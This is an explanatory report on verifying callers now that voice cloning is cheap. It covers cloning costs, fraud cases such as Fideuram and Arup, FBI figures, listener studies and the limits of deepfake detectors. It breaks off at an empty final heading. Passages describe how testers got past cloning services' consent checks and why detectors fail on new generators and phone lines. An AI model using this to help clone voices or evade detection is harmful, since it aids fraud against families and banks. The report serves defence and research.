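# Verifying who is speaking once voice cloning is cheap

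## What can be checked when someone calls, and what did voice cloning change?

Caller authentication means establishing, during a phone call, who is speaking and whether to act on their request. Banks do this with passwords, codes and software, while families and colleagues do it without thinking, by recognising the voice. For most of the telephone's history, recognising the voice worked well enough because a fraudster could rarely imitate a stranger's grandson convincingly. Voice cloning, in which a computer uses a recording of a real person to generate speech that sounds like them, has made that habit unreliable. The recording can be a few seconds long, the software can be free, and the person being copied may never find out.

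A cloned voice does more or less harm depending on what else the listener relies on, so it helps to separate the things a check on a call can establish.

### Five things a check can establish

1. The number is genuine: the call comes from the telephone number on the screen, and the caller has a right to use it. Making a call display a number the caller has no right to use is caller ID spoofing.
2. The line or device is the usual one: the call comes from the handset and SIM card that this person normally uses.
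3. The voice matches: it sounds like the person, to a listener who knows them or to software that holds a recording.
4. The person is who they say they are.
5. The person is entitled to make the request.

Suppose a bank receives a call that appears to come from a customer named Ruth. The number is genuine, but the mobile company moved it yesterday to a new SIM card held by a stranger. Or her son calls from her phone, and the voice doesn't match. If he uses a clone of her voice, the voice matches, but the speaker is still not Ruth. Or Ruth herself calls from her own phone and asks to empty her mother's account, over which she has no authority. The bank should refuse, even though her identity is not in doubt.

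The checks can also fail when the caller is genuine. If Ruth calls from a hotel with a heavy cold, her number, line and voice will all be wrong. These are only evidence of identity, and a bank that treated them as conclusive would let in some impostors and turn away some customers. Entitlement is separate from identity and depends on a record, such as the list of people who may operate an account or a company's rules on who approves payments, so nothing a caller says or sounds like can establish it.

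Voice cloning means that a matching voice no longer establishes who is speaking, but it leaves the other checks as strong or as weak as they were. This is harmful because people often trust the voice and skip the rest, as when a father hears his daughter crying and does not check whether the number is hers.

Ruth may also call the bank herself, pass every check, and ask to move her own money because someone has deceived her into doing it. Authentication can't catch this, because the caller really is Ruth.

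### Something known, something held, part of the body

Security engineers sort evidence of a person's identity into three kinds: something the person knows, such as a password; something they hold, such as a phone or a device that generates codes; and a feature of their body or behaviour, such as a fingerprint or voice. Biometrics is the measurement of such features by machine. Voice biometrics software compares a caller's voice with a stored recording or model to decide whether both come from the same person.

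A voice has drawbacks as evidence of identity that a password or a phone does not. People expose their voices in voicemail greetings and online videos. They can change a stolen password or replace a lost phone quickly, but they cannot get a new voice. Over the telephone, the sound comes from equipment the caller controls, so the bank cannot see whether a person or a loudspeaker produced it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prohibits voice comparison in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), its rules for authenticating people who use online services. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the part that covers each type of evidence, states: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." An organisation may use other biometrics only together with a physical device, and must always offer an alternative to them. NIST's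 *Change Log* lists the voice prohibition among the changes from the previous edition, which dates from 2020. The guidelines are written for federal agencies and do not bind a private bank's call centre, so outside government they serve as expert judgement. The requirements also say that before sending a code by telephone, an organisation should look for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card or the transfer of the number to another company.

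People use the three kinds of evidence at home too. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, includes answers the organisation received when it asked the public in February 2024 whether a scammer had ever called them in the voice of someone they knew. A grandmother in New York heard a voice exactly like her grandson's, but the caller said "Gramma" and her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth", so something known gave the caller away. A parent in Minnesota heard what sounded like their daughter crying hysterically before a supposed officer took over the call. The parent then opened a location-sharing app and saw that the daughter was at home, so the evidence was something held, the daughter's own phone. Another New Yorker went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 for a grandson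 and was warned by the teller that it was a scam, but did not believe the teller because the voice had seemed certain to be the grandson's.

People volunteered these stories and judged the likeness by ear, so none of them proves that a caller used a clone. The stories are better evidence of how listeners behave. Those who saw through the call did so because they had a second piece of evidence to weigh against the voice, and the teller's warning shows that even this may not be enough once a listener feels certain.

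### What cloning needs and costs

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of voice cloning tools, some free and some paid, from six companies. Its researchers tried to clone the voice of one of the organisation's own employees from publicly available audio, and easily succeeded with the products from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Those four companies only asked the user to confirm a legal right to the voice, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI required the user to speak a specific phrase first. NBC Miami reported that the researchers also got past Resemble AI's safeguard, so it counted five products with weak protection, while Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counts four that failed to take basic steps.

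A custom voice clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI, and nothing at Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript. Those four required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect credit card details, so that investigators could trace a fraudulent recording to a customer, and that they confirm the speaker's consent with a unique script.

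Recommendations of that kind reach only companies that run cloning as a service, and by 2026 users no longer needed such a service. In January the Qwen Team released a model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, described in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), under a licence that lets anyone download, use and alter it. In November the company Zyphra released a much smaller model, which is also free to download. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues designed it to run in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). When the software runs on the user's own machine, the user doesn't have to open an account or tick a box, and no company holds a record of what the user made.

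Voice clones are high in quality, though uneven. An expert's outlook in Fortune (2025) held that cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", with a few seconds of audio enough to reproduce a person's intonation, pauses and breathing. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones can sound as real to listeners as human voices. But *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-TTS and three other systems on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control, and found that the kind of speech explained four times more of the variation in results than the choice of system did. Qwen3-TTS led the others on intelligibility and trailed them on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. A system that scores well on sentences read aloud may therefore still fail to imitate someone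 crying convincingly. Even so, a fraudster needs only one clone that convinces one frightened listener, and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

Two further changes matter as much as fidelity. Brookman described software that converts a scammer's speech into another person's voice during the call, so the scammer can answer unexpected questions that a prepared recording could not. Researching the target has also become cheaper. Brookman cited a study in which free AI services cut the cost of writing a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient from $4.60 to 12 cents. Cheaper research weakens "something known" as evidence of identity, because a caller who has looked into a family can pass a casual test of family knowledge. A Consumer Reports member in Massachusetts, who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, fell for a call in a nephew's voice partly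 because the caller knew details about the family.

### Four situations

In synthetic voice fraud, a person uses a cloned or otherwise computer-generated voice to pass as someone else. Its four main forms differ in who calls whom and, more importantly, in what the listener can compare the voice with.

In the first, a caller poses to a consumer as a relative or an official. The false relative usually claims to be in an emergency, such as a crash, an arrest or being stranded while travelling, asks for money at once and begs the listener not to tell the parents. Cloning lets the caller imitate the voice the listener remembers. The listener has no such memory of a police officer's or court official's voice, so a caller posing as one only needs to sound plausible.

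As with the official, the quality of a voice clone hardly matters when a fraudster poses as bank staff, because few people know anyone at their bank by voice. Customers are more likely to be persuaded by seeing the bank's number on the screen, or by a caller who knows which card they use. Computer-generated speech can still help the fraudster by providing a fluent, patient voice for any number of calls.

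A scammer can also call a bank and pose as a customer. The scammer then has to deceive either a call-centre worker who has never spoken to the customer or software that compares the caller's voice with a stored recording. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) quoted Rahul Sood, chief product officer of Pindrop, which sells authentication and fraud-detection tools, naming account takeover through call centres as one of the threats to business. Hearing the caller's voice helps the worker little, and a scammer can deceive them with or without a clone. Only a voice close enough to match the recording can fool the software.

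Last, someone posing as a manager or adviser contacts an employee and asks for a payment or for access. As with the false relative, the listener often knows the real voice, and the supposed caller's rank adds pressure to comply. In the best-known early case, in 2019, the managing director of a British energy company sent $240,000 to Hungary because he believed the caller was his boss. Fraud by cloned voice is therefore older than the free tools, which have increased the number of people who can attempt it. Companies often fail to check whether the caller is entitled to make the request. Even a real chief executive may have no right to order a large transfer by telephone, and if an employer enforces a rule against such orders, its staff do not need to judge the caller's voice.

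### Authorised and unauthorised payments

When one of these calls succeeds and money leaves an account, the legal question is who gave the instruction. In the United Kingdom, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. This test does not depend on whether the payer understood what was going on.

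Two calls with equally good voice clones can have opposite legal results. If a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and calls her mother, who logs in to her bank and sends £3,000, the payment is authorised because the mother followed the agreed procedure. This is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making the payment themselves. If a fraudster instead clones the mother's voice and persuades her bank by phone to send the same amount, the payment is unauthorised because she did not consent to it.

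*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require the bank to refund an unauthorised payment as soon as practicable, and at the latest by the end of the business day after it learns of the transaction. Exceptions include cases where the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds in writing. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported that customers got all their money back in more than 98 per cent of unauthorised cases in the first half of 2025, according to FF News.

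The deceived mother had no comparable right until October 2024, when the UK began requiring payment firms to repay most victims of domestic APP fraud. The consumer organisation Which? traces this change to a formal complaint it made in 2016. The industry draws the same distinction in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which has separate sections for unauthorised fraud (by card, cheque and remote banking) and APP fraud.

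A caller posing as a relative normally obtains an authorised payment, while one posing as a customer normally obtains an unauthorised one. A payment that an employee makes for a caller posing as a manager is ordinarily authorised too, provided the employee had the power to make it and followed the procedure the company agreed with its bank. A caller posing as bank staff can obtain either kind. If the caller frightens a customer into moving savings to a "safe" account, the customer has authorised the transfer. If the caller persuades the customer to read out a one-time passcode, then uses it to set up a digital wallet and spend from it, the customer has helped without consenting to any payment, and UK Finance treats the loss as unauthorised.

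Banks say newer scams increasingly blur the line between payments the victim made and payments the scammer made, because it is unclear when the victim loses control of the account. They reported this to Open Banking (2026), the UK body behind the system that lets apps start payments directly from bank accounts. For example, a customer who spends an hour on the phone with someone posing as a bank employee, approving some steps and merely permitting others, may have made only some of the payments.

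## How much fraud uses a cloned voice?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), published in April, gave the first official American count of crime involving AI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime from the public, labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 "AI related", and the people who filed them reported losing $893 million. These complaints accounted for about 2 per cent of the million IC3 received that year and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses. The label covers far more than cloned voices, and the FBI gives no separate total for them, so the $893 million is a poor guide to losses from voice cloning.

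### What "AI related" means

Under the FBI's definition, a complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)", even if nobody has established that the criminals used AI. A complaint from someone who lost money to a fake firm that promised to trade shares with AI software would qualify, even if the fraud needed nothing more advanced than a website. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

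The table compares AI-related complaints with all reported losses for the crimes in which a voice is most likely to matter, and for investment fraud, which accounted for most of the losses.

| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
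| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| False technical or customer support | 574 | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Impersonating government | 260 | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All types | 22,364 | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

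Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations with possible victims. It also describes investment clubs that promote themselves with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Some of those voices are clones, but they serve as advertising, and victims do not rely on them to identify a caller.

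Cloned voices on calls matter more in business email compromise, which is fraud against people and companies that regularly pay by bank transfer. The fraudster usually takes over or imitates an email account and sends false payment instructions. The FBI says chatbots can write these emails in a chief executive's style and a cloned voice can also request the payment, but it does not divide the $30 million between the two methods.

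Family emergency scams come under romance and confidence fraud. The FBI says scammers making "distress" calls use voice cloning to sound like a loved one in trouble, and that victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams in 2025. The FBI's wording leaves unclear whether that total includes scams in which the caller faked distress without a cloned voice.

Together, the $5 million and the $30 million mean that complainants who mentioned AI lost at most about $35 million to callers posing as relatives or bosses. That is 4 per cent of the AI-related losses and less than 0.2 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI. The real sum is smaller, because some of the business cases will have involved only email. Counting people who posed as officials would raise the maximum by up to $7 million. Part of the $13 million in employment fraud came from false job applicants, some of whom disguise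 their voices in online interviews, although the FBI says their aim is generally access to a company's network.

People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, or 39 per cent. Their share of reported losses from all online crime was similar, at 37 per cent, so there is little sign in these figures that AI has shifted fraud towards older people.

The figures are also rough. Each complaint has only one type of crime, but the FBI's rows for AI-related complaints add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, which leaves almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million without a type. The number of complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another. The FBI did not track AI in earlier years, so its figures cannot show whether the problem is growing.

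### How far the count falls short

Whether people who report a fraud suspect AI, and so can mention it, depends on the kind of call. A mother who pays and then finds her daughter safe at home knows that she heard an imitation, but a man who pays a fake court official makes no such discovery and has no reason to mention AI. Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million. Only 260 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, which doesn't establish whether computer-generated speech caused much of the rise or none of it.

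When a fraudster calls a bank posing as a customer, the customer never hears the voice and sees only that the money is gone. The bank takes the call and may have a recording of it. Complaints from the public will therefore miss almost all fraud of this kind, however large the losses.

Victims can also suspect AI wrongly. A sobbing voice on a poor line could be almost anyone's, and a person who has read about voice cloning may mistake an accomplice shouting in the background for a clone. These errors raise the count, though probably by less than missed clones lower it.

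Investment complaints that mention AI came to $632 million, while all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. The FBI says this shows that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. The FBI may be right, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraud involved no AI.

AARP, the US organisation for older people, says fraud is often underreported. One reason may be that victims don't know they are being deceived. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and the FBI says 78 per cent of them did not know it was fraud. Investment fraud can run for months before the victim tries to withdraw money and fails, but a family usually discovers that a distress call was fake as soon as they reach the relative. People who don't report these calls more likely stay silent because they are embarrassed or see no hope of getting the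 money back.

Underreporting affects every kind of fraud, so by itself it raises the total but not the share that involves a cloned voice. For that share to be much larger than the complaints suggest, victims of cloned voices would have to report less often than other victims, or fail to recognise that the voice was cloned. Such a failure is plausible with callers posing as officials and certain with call centres, but less plausible with callers posing as relatives. Reported losses to these distress calls are $5 million. If the true loss were twenty times that, it would be $100 million, about a ninth of the reported losses to romance and confidence fraud.

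Companies that sell fraud protection or advice on fraud publish much larger numbers. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The starting figure cannot be only fraud that used AI, because it is close to the $12.5 billion in losses from all online crime reported to the FBI in 2023. The forecast is a guess about how fast fraud might grow once AI is widely available, and it includes no measurement of voice cloning. The FBI's incomplete count is a better guide to how common cloned voices are.

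UK industry totals do not fill the gap either, because they divide fraud by how the money was paid.

### Fideuram

In February 2026 fraudsters took about €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender. That is about three times the $35 million ceiling on losses in a year of American complaints about scammers impersonating relatives and bosses.

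According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the fraud began when Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller, apparently a senior partner at a prominent law firm, then confirmed the instruction. Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

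Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that the message said the money had to pass through Fideuram's treasury for technical reasons. Molesini knew the lawyer and recognised the voice. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then named the companies and foreign accounts to pay, and the finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instructions. The real lawyer knew nothing about it. The transfers left within a few hours, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026).

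Nearly all of the Reuters account, including the statement that the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said that prosecutors in Milan were investigating a foreign national living outside Europe on suspicion of computer fraud. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Forbes Italia and il Giornale repeated a report from the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, so they don't independently confirm it.

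The theft is better documented than the cloning. Il Giornale names the prosecutors in charge of the case and the judge who ordered the seizure of €13 million, but none of these accounts mentions a recording of the call or a technical analysis of it. The chairman recognised the voice, which is good evidence that the imitation was convincing, but a gifted human mimic might also have convinced him.

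The case belongs with the calls in which someone poses as a manager or adviser. The missing check was a call to Messina on a number the bank already held, and no published account describes anyone making one before the money left. The message, the telephone call and the emails seemed to confirm one another, but the fraudsters had started all three, so together they were no better evidence than the first message alone.

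Checking who was speaking would not have helped the finance director, because the instruction came from the real chairman. At that stage, only a rule about who could authorize the payment could have stopped it, such as one requiring the parent bank's treasury to confirm any transfer made on its behalf. Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had gone.

Fideuram quickly alerted banks and authorities in several countries, and a bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back, according to il Giornale. Prosecutors in Milan, working with magistrates in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered its seizure. The two people who spoke to Reuters said roughly €53 million had been recovered and about €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. A second article, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp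 e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), gives €59 million recovered. That closes the gap, but the figure may simply be €95 million minus the missing €36 million. The fraudsters had already converted the missing money into cryptocurrency.

It is not unusual to recover more than half of the money when a bank reports a transfer at once. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent. Victims reported these cases in time for the team to act, so the recovery rate for all fraud is certainly lower.

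The public learned of the Fideuram fraud seven months after it happened. Molesini resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons, and he is not under investigation. Fideuram had reported the fraud to prosecutors, so it would be in their files, but anyone compiling cases from the news in the summer of 2026 would have missed the largest one. Such delays are a reason to distrust published lists of cases as well as official totals.

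Prosecutors in Milan are investigating two other frauds on banks that involved cloned voices, according to il Giornale. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million in transactions in May 2026, and investigators recovered part of the money in Barcelona after it had passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. In the other, a smaller institution lost about €2 million and recovered some of it in Croatia. The prosecutors have so far found no link between the three cases.

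Large frauds of this type can succeed without a cloned voice. False instructions cost the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million and the gaming company Sisal €5.5 million, according to il Giornale, which treats the cloned voice as what sets the Fideuram case apart. A clone may have made the chairman more willing to believe the message, but nobody can say how much of the €95 million the fraudsters would have obtained without it.

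### Arup, an imitated minister and imitated US officials

The best-known earlier case involved fake video as well as fake voices. In early 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about HK$200 million ($25 million) after a video call with fabricated versions of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had at first been suspicious of a message announcing a secret transaction, but the call removed the doubt. As at Fideuram, someone posed as a manager, and the extra confirmation came from the fraudsters themselves. The employee discovered the fraud after contacting head office. Contacting head office a few days earlier would have prevented it.

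A year later, fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. According to il Giornale, they said the money would free two hostages in the Middle East, who did not exist, and prosecutors later returned almost all of it to Moratti. Reuters also reports that the fraudsters used AI to mimic the minister.

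Here a caller posed as an official to a private person, but a minister's voice is familiar from television, and the fraudsters could easily find recordings of it. The missing check was a call to the ministry's published number. The request should also have failed because a minister has no authority to collect a ransom from a private citizen by telephone.

The FBI warned the public on 15 May 2025 that criminals were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, and on 19 December it warned that the impersonation was continuing. Many of the people who received the messages were current or former officials. The senders wanted access to personal accounts, so the fraud combines impersonating an official with impersonating a colleague who asks an employee for access. A recipient could have exposed it by contacting the official through a number they already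 had before replying or following a link. A total of reported losses would leave out this kind of fraud when a stolen account costs its owner no money, as it may. It would also leave out the January 2024 robocalls to New Hampshire voters in a clone of President Biden's voice, which cost the voters no money.

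## Can a listener or a detector tell a cloned voice from a real one?

The New Hampshire robocalls used a clone of President Biden's voice made with ElevenLabs' cloning service. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same service to clone 220 people's voices and played the results to 604 listeners. They tested separately whether a clone sounds like the original speaker and whether it sounds human. Only sounding human matters for a caller posing as an official.

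### Does the clone sound like the same person?

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners did not know that some of the voices were computer-generated. The median listener answered "same" for 100 per cent of pairs when both clips were real recordings of one speaker, and for 83 per cent when one was a clone of that speaker's voice. The figure was 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices, so the listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

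The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the result as 80 per cent and treats it as a sign of greater impersonation risk. But the figure comes from people comparing two short clips of strangers' voices, whereas a mother on the telephone compares the caller with a voice she has known for years.

A larger test, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), produced a lower score. It collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, and listeners matched a clone to a genuine recording of the same speaker 59 per cent of the time. This is not very reassuring, because listeners also made many mistakes with real voices. They matched two genuine recordings of one speaker from different occasions only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for two parts of the same recording. They also mistook two different speakers of the same gender, age bracket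 and accent group for one person 26 per cent of the time.

Listeners were therefore 22 points less likely to match the real speaker when the recordings came from different occasions, and a further 10 points less likely to match a clone. In Barrington's study, each speaker answered a series of prompts on a web page, probably in one sitting, which may explain why listeners there matched genuine pairs so easily. A bank employee who has heard a customer once before is in a situation closer to the one Tang and Groh tested, and would often doubt the real customer too.

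There is much less evidence about listeners who know the voice. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 listening studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* In one of them, people familiar with a university professor heard a clone of the professor's voice and recognised it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time. Another experiment, reported in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, suggests that familiarity helps a little. Researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Listeners who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy.

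A clone of a friend's voice is easier to detect in an experiment than in an unexpected call. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice and called the other from what appeared to be the first person's number. The cloned voice and familiar number were highly persuasive together, and participants thought they would work especially well in a family emergency. The study had only 14 participants, too few to establish a success rate, and it can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the caller ID.

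### Does it sound human?

Barrington and colleagues played their other 300 listeners one clip at a time and asked whether it was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67 per cent of the genuine voices and 61 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One in five did no better than chance on the clones. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so the researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. That advice is weaker against the live voice conversion Brookman described, since the scammer's natural hesitations may come through.

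According to the preprint of the study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Farid is also co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Labs, which develops techniques for detecting AI-generated content. Such a company benefits if people believe their ears are unreliable, but other laboratories have reached similar results.

Lavan and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 50 listeners in the UK. One compared 40 genuine voices with clones of the same 40 people. Listeners called 62 per cent of the real voices human and 58 per cent of the clones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another experiment added generic AI voices, which copy nobody in particular. Listeners called 72 per cent of the real voices human, 70 per cent of the clones and 39 per cent of the generic voices.

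The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from every clip, including the genuine ones, so listeners lacked some clues they might have used. Listeners called the real recordings human 81 per cent of the time when the only fakes were generic voices, but 62 per cent of the time when the fakes were clones. The real recordings were identical in both cases, so listeners' judgements of them depended partly on which fakes they were mixed with.

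The same thing may be happening outside the laboratory. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and fakes from 138 systems.

| Share of clips judged correctly | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |

In 2026, players caught almost as many fakes as in 2021 but rejected many more genuine recordings. Müller and Choong read this as growing distrust of real speech. But some of the genuine clips in 2026 came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so part of the change may be due to harder recordings. Players did worse on newer fakes, but their overall score on fakes stayed nearly the same because the 2026 game still included many older systems. They caught only 61 per cent of fakes from commercial services, and 66 per cent of those from systems that generate speech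 piece by piece, as chatbots generate text. Müller also works for Resemble AI, one of the cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested.

In two smaller studies from 2026, people did worse than chance, but neither result is strong evidence. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts for bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, so its clips were more realistic than most. Its 22 participants judged only 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly. But the AI voices were generic, and the human ones came from two people reading a script with the "um"s written in, which could make anyone sound artificial. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) asked 47 people to mark the suspicious passages in each recording. A listener who correctly distrusted a wholly synthetic clip but marked only one moment in it would have scored close to zero.

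Practice helps somewhat when listeners get immediate feedback, which telephone calls don't provide. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, were right 67 per cent of the time in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15, with no further improvement after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their answers.

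The evidence on older listeners conflicts. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025) compared 58 adults with an average age of 31 and 60 with an average age of 61. The older group mistook computer voices for human ones more often. In a second experiment with 161 people, those who were better at telling the voices apart were also better at recognising emotion in a voice, regardless of their hearing. Müller and Choong found no trend with age, but their participants were mostly young. Barrington and colleagues also found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, whose average age was 35. Older people may well be easier to deceive, but none of these studies tested that with clones and a large number of older listeners.

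Herrmann and Cui also removed all sound above 4 kilohertz for half of their listeners, roughly as an ordinary telephone call does, and found no measurable difference in how well people told the voices apart. However, they used Google's WaveNet voices, which are not clones. A real scam call also has compression and noise, and the listener is worried. Gohsen and colleagues tried to imitate distraction by giving 30 people a light memory task and found no general loss of accuracy. But a memory task is a poor substitute for the distress of hearing that a relative has been arrested.

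### How a detector works

A deepfake detector is a program that decides whether speech came from a person or a computer. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) identifies two basic difficulties: a detector may be given speech from an unfamiliar kind of generator, and every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. King also warns that voice biometrics systems are highly vulnerable to generated speech and must be used with a detector.

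A detector scores each recording and flags it as fake if the score passes a threshold that the operator chooses. Moving the threshold to catch more fakes also means flagging more genuine speech. Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it flags. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

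The best-known tests come from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in which teams run their detectors on the same recordings. The fifth, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), combined real speech recorded by volunteers in varied conditions with fakes from contemporary generators. The final evaluation included 16 types of attack, according to a competing team's paper, *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024). The organisers' reference detectors did relatively poorly, and most entries beat them. The entry from Reality Defender, a detection company, had an equal error rate of 5.5 per cent.

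By 2026 commercial detectors did far better on the same recordings. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on the company Neural Defend's own detector, quotes an academic leaderboard on which four rival products had equal error rates between 0.38 and 0.79 per cent. Neural Defend reports about one error in 1,300 recordings for its own product, and says it is as reliable on WhatsApp and mobile calls as on clean files. Those results come from transmission conditions within ASVspoof 5, so they test how calls and messaging apps affect detection, but not whether the product detects newer voice generators.

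An equal error rate also flatters a detector in a way that matters to a bank. Researchers find the threshold after they know which recordings were fake, but a bank has to set it beforehand. The ASVspoof 5 organisers called this a neglected problem. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports results from a leaderboard run by Podonos, which tests each product at its default threshold. The paper lists five detectors whose errors were too large for its chart:

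| Detector | Genuine speech flagged as fake | AI speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| NII Synthetiq | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| DetectifAI | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |

A call centre that installed Reality Defender's detector with these settings would challenge more than half of its genuine callers, although a competitor chose these examples and better products exist.

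### New generators and telephone lines

A detector trained on the output of certain generators learns to recognise the traces those generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers did not reveal in advance which generators entrants would face, and calls this the competition's defining difficulty.

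*VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on recent generators and on recordings that had gone through routine processing. The best had an equal error rate of 29 per cent, and many did about as well as guessing or worse. A company that keeps retraining its detector should do much better, but it can train only on generators that have already been released. Müller and Choong's own detector, trained partly on private data, was right 94.5 per cent of the time overall and 83.7 per cent on fakes from the chatbot-like systems.

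Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier attempt at a more realistic benchmark, collected fakes that had circulated on social media or that people had submitted to detection services in 2024. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) calls it a watershed, but adds that neither it nor the older benchmarks contain fakes from the newest generators of 2024 and 2025. The paper also describes two gaps that matter for telephone fraud. Most detection research uses calm, read speech, although the supposed relative in a scam call is usually crying. Most detectors also expect a complete recording, but a listener needs the warning during the call.

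Telephones make cloned voices harder to detect. They discard high frequencies, where Herrmann and Cui noticed that computer speech had less detail than human speech. A detector that relies on that difference will fail on a phone call. Compression and noise can also blur other traces of cloning or add oddities to a genuine voice. Forensic analysts face the same problem with short or degraded recordings, and *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes reliable detection as largely unresolved.

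### How many alarms would be real?

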